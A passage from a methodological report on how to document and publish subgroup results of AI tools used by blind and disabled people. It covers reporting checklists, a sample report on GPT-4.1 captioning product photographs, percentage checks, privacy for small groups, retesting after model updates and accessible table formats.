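| Group definition | The rule for who belongs, and the exact question participants answered | Different rules select different people |
| Numbers | How many people took part, and how many trials each person did | A thousand trials from eight people say little about other people |
| Source of inputs | Who took the photographs or wrote the requests, and why | Pictures from the web are usually easier than blind people's own |
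| Assistive technology and settings | The screen reader or magnifier, and the model's instructions and settings | A product may work with one screen reader and fail with another |
| Model version and date | The exact version, and when the test took place | Developers can change a model without changing its name |
| Scores | The number correct, the total, the percentage and the confidence interval for each group | Readers can check the figures and calculate any gap |
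| Error severity | How many errors were severe, and what counted as severe | A wrong dose matters more than a missing flavour |
| Undetected errors | How many wrong answers participants accepted | People act on errors they don't notice |
| Exclusions | Which people, inputs and trials the evaluator left out, and why | Leaving out hard cases raises the score |
| Groups not tested | Relevant groups with no participants | Readers might assume that the results apply to them |

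A report can't always state the exact version of a model. Garg and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-4.1 in their test of product photographs, but Google offered no dated version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so someone who repeats the test can't be certain of using the same Gemini model. The researchers also compressed Llama and Molmo to fit their computers. Earlier research suggests that compression makes little difference to accuracy, but a report should still mention it.

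Hanuschock and Silverman set a good example by reporting their exclusions in enough detail for readers to judge whether each was reasonable. In the AFB survey, 705 people answered "yes" or "I am not sure" when asked whether they had used AI to turn pictures into text. Ten skipped the later questions, and another 73 indicated in a later answer that they hadn't used it, which left 622.

### A sample report

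This table applies the list to GPT-4.1's results in the product test. The intervals are calculated from the published counts.

| Item | GPT-4.1 on household products |
|---|---|
| Group definition | Blind people who sent photographs to VizWiz. **Not reported:** how much they could see |
| Number of people | **Not reported** |
| Number of trials | 1,859 photographs, with one caption each |
| Source of inputs | Photographs that blind people took when they wanted help |
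| Assistive technology | **Not reported** |
| Model settings | The same instructions for every photograph, temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, at most 500 tokens |
| Model version | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 |
| Date of test | **Not reported** |
| Score on clean photographs | 718 of 729 (98.5%), interval 97.3% to 99.2% |
| Score on flawed photographs | 846 of 1,130 (74.9%), interval 72.3% to 77.3% |
| Score for sighted people's photographs | **Not measured** |
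| Error severity | **Not reported** |
| Undetected errors | **Not measured** |
| Exclusions | Photographs that people couldn't identify, those neither clearly clean nor clearly flawed, and those showing several products, clothing, money, books or printed papers |
| Groups not tested | Sighted people, and blind people in countries where English is not the main language |

(Temperature and top-p control how much a model's wording varies from one attempt to the next.)

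Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. GPT-4.1 got 295 captions wrong, and a few people could sort them by severity without running the model again. Measuring undetected errors would require new sessions in which blind people hear the captions and decide whether to believe them. The evaluator can probably no longer find out what assistive technology the photographers used.

The missing number of people also matters for the intervals, which are too narrow if a few people took many of the photographs.

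A report should also describe how reliably people judged the answers. Garg and colleagues had all four researchers judge the same 200 captions before dividing up the rest. Their agreement was 0.859, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Without such a check, a low score might just mean that one judge was stricter than the others.

### Percentages need their counts

The AFB survey also asked users of AI captions whether a mistake had affected them negatively.

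| Caption users | Said yes | Published percentage | Calculated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf or hard of hearing | 13 of 54 | 24% | 24% |
| Hearing, with another disability | 57 of 473 | 15% | 12% |
| Nondisabled | 14 of 315 | 4% | 4% |

The 15% appears to be a mistake, since 57 is 12% of 473. The 57 is probably right, because the three counts add up to 84, the total that Hanuschock and Silverman give. For 15% to be correct, about 93 of the 473 people would have had to skip the question, which seems unlikely when the other two percentages use everyone in their groups.

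The three-point difference matters because hearing people with other disabilities seem closer to deaf and hard-of-hearing users at 15%, but are closer to nondisabled users at 12%. Readers can find the mistake only because the survey report gives the counts as well as the percentages.

A percentage can also be correct but easy to misunderstand if the report doesn't give its denominator. Garg and colleagues write that two-thirds of participants (67.1%, or 49 people) found taking a good photograph the hardest part of getting a caption. Their survey had 86 participants, and 49 is 57% of 86, so the 67.1% must refer to the 73 or so who answered that question. Writing "49 of 73" would have made this clear.

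### One figure or a full table

Some people want developers to prominently publish the score of the worst-served group. A single figure is easy to compare and can be written into a contract. It also makes it harder to hide a bad result in a long table.

However, the worst score can depend on very few cases. The product test illustrates this problem, although it divides the flawed photographs into nine categories, such as "blur and rotation", rather than dividing people into groups.

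| Model | All flawed photographs | Worst category |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 846 of 1,130 (74.9%) | 43 of 75 (57.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 810 of 1,130 (71.7%) | 45 of 75 (60.0%) |

GPT-4.1 was right on 36 more photographs than Gemini overall, but Gemini comes out ahead by two photographs when each model is judged on its worst category. GPT-4.1 did worst on photographs with blur and rotation, and Gemini did worst on a mixed category of rarer combinations.

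It is probably best to publish the full table of subgroup results, with the worst result at the top alongside its count and interval. The full table lets people look up the result closest to their own situation. Someone who uses a magnifier, for example, has little use for the worst score if it belongs to screen-reader users. The evaluator should decide before the test how large a group must be for its result to go at the top, and still show smaller groups in the table.

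### Small groups and privacy

Publishing results for very small groups can reveal private information. One team interviewed by Moharana and colleagues had an image generator that made mistakes when depicting people with limb differences, and considered looking for colleagues with prosthetic limbs to help. If the team had found two and published a result for "employees with prosthetic limbs", their co-workers would have known how those two people did. A result for 13 of 54 anonymous survey respondents from across a country carries far less risk.

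As a precaution, evaluators usually withhold results for groups below a minimum size, but readers may still be able to calculate them from the other figures. Suppose an evaluator tests an app with 40 blind people, 35 people with low vision and 3 people who are both deaf and blind. The evaluator withholds the result for the three but reports that 60 of the 78 participants completed the task, including 31 of the blind participants and 28 of those with low vision. Anyone can subtract 31 and 28 from 60 to find that one of the three succeeded. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to withhold another figure or combine two of the groups.

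Mitchell and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they barely depend on any one person. This works well for large groups, but in a group of three, the noise needed to hide one person's result would make the figure useless.

Withholding a small group's results also has a drawback, because the smallest groups are often the ones that products serve worst. An evaluator can ask the members of a small group whether they agree to publication, after explaining that other people might recognise them. If they refuse, the table should have "withheld to protect participants" in that cell, so that readers know the group was tested. The minimum group size should be a number of people, not trials. A result based on 500 trials from one person could identify that person, while a result based on nine photographs by nine unknown people is statistically weak but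 probably identifies nobody.

### Numbers and individual accounts

In the AFB survey, one person wrote that AI captions had shown the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony. A developer who reads this can test how well the captions handle dates.

Whoever writes the report can choose accounts that support their own view, such as a developer who picks a grateful user or a critic who picks the most frightening error. The report should therefore state the rule for choosing accounts, such as "every severe error" or "everyone in a group of fewer than ten". Accounts can also identify people more easily than numbers can, because a ceremony date or a rare medicine may be enough to reveal who someone is. The evaluator should change or remove such details and let each participant approve the text.

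### Testing again after an update

A developer's improvements can make old results misleading. Mitchell and colleagues compared versions 1 and 5 of a model that detects abusive comments. Version 1 performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 performed much more evenly. They recommend a new model card for every release.

That is a lot to ask when new models are released so often. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, all dated between 19 May and 2 September 2026. Four researchers in the product test spent more than three months on the flawed photographs alone. Testing every new model live would also overburden blind volunteers.

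Much of this work only has to be done once, though. The product photographs now have verified answers, so testing another model means generating and judging 1,859 new captions. A developer could run recorded tests like this on every version and save live sessions for larger changes, such as a new interface, a clear change in the recorded results or a new way of declining to answer. The report should give the model version for each result, because it may include recorded tests of the newest model alongside live sessions from a year earlier.

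The same model name can refer to different versions. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Its card also has a dated list of changes, which shows that OpenAI corrected some of GPT-6 Astra's health scores 19 days after publication because of a mistake in the test setup. Subgroup reports need a similar list so that buyers who relied on the old figures can see that they changed.

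### Making the report accessible

Blind people and people with cognitive impairments should be able to read the results about them. The smile detector's card shows results by group in charts, which a screen reader can't read without a text version. Garg and colleagues also chart parts of their survey, and don't label counts of five or fewer because the bars are too small. Blind readers can't estimate those counts from the length of the bars, as sighted readers can.

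Screen-reader users usually move through a table one cell at a time. If the author has marked the headings properly, the software reads out the relevant heading with each value, so the user hears "Score on flawed photographs" before "846 of 1,130". Merged cells can prevent this, and a picture of a table has no cells to move through. Every cell should contain something, because an empty one could mean zero, "not measured" or "withheld". Colour or bold type shouldn't be the only sign of a missing result, since many screen readers don't announce either by default. Narrow tables help people who magnify the screen see a row's label and value together.

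A plain-language version needs short sentences and whole numbers. For the product test, it might read:

"We tested an AI called GPT-4.1. It looked at photos of food and other things people buy. Blind people took the photos. When the photos were clear, the AI was almost always right. When the photos were blurred, turned or cut off, it was right about 75 times out of 100. It was wrong about 25 times. Some mistakes could be dangerous. We did not count how many. We did not check if blind people noticed the mistakes."

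This version leaves out the confidence intervals and the model's settings, which few of its readers would need. It keeps the warnings about what nobody measured, because some people will read only this version. The evaluator should test it by asking people with cognitive impairments comprehension questions, such as whether the AI is always right about medicine.
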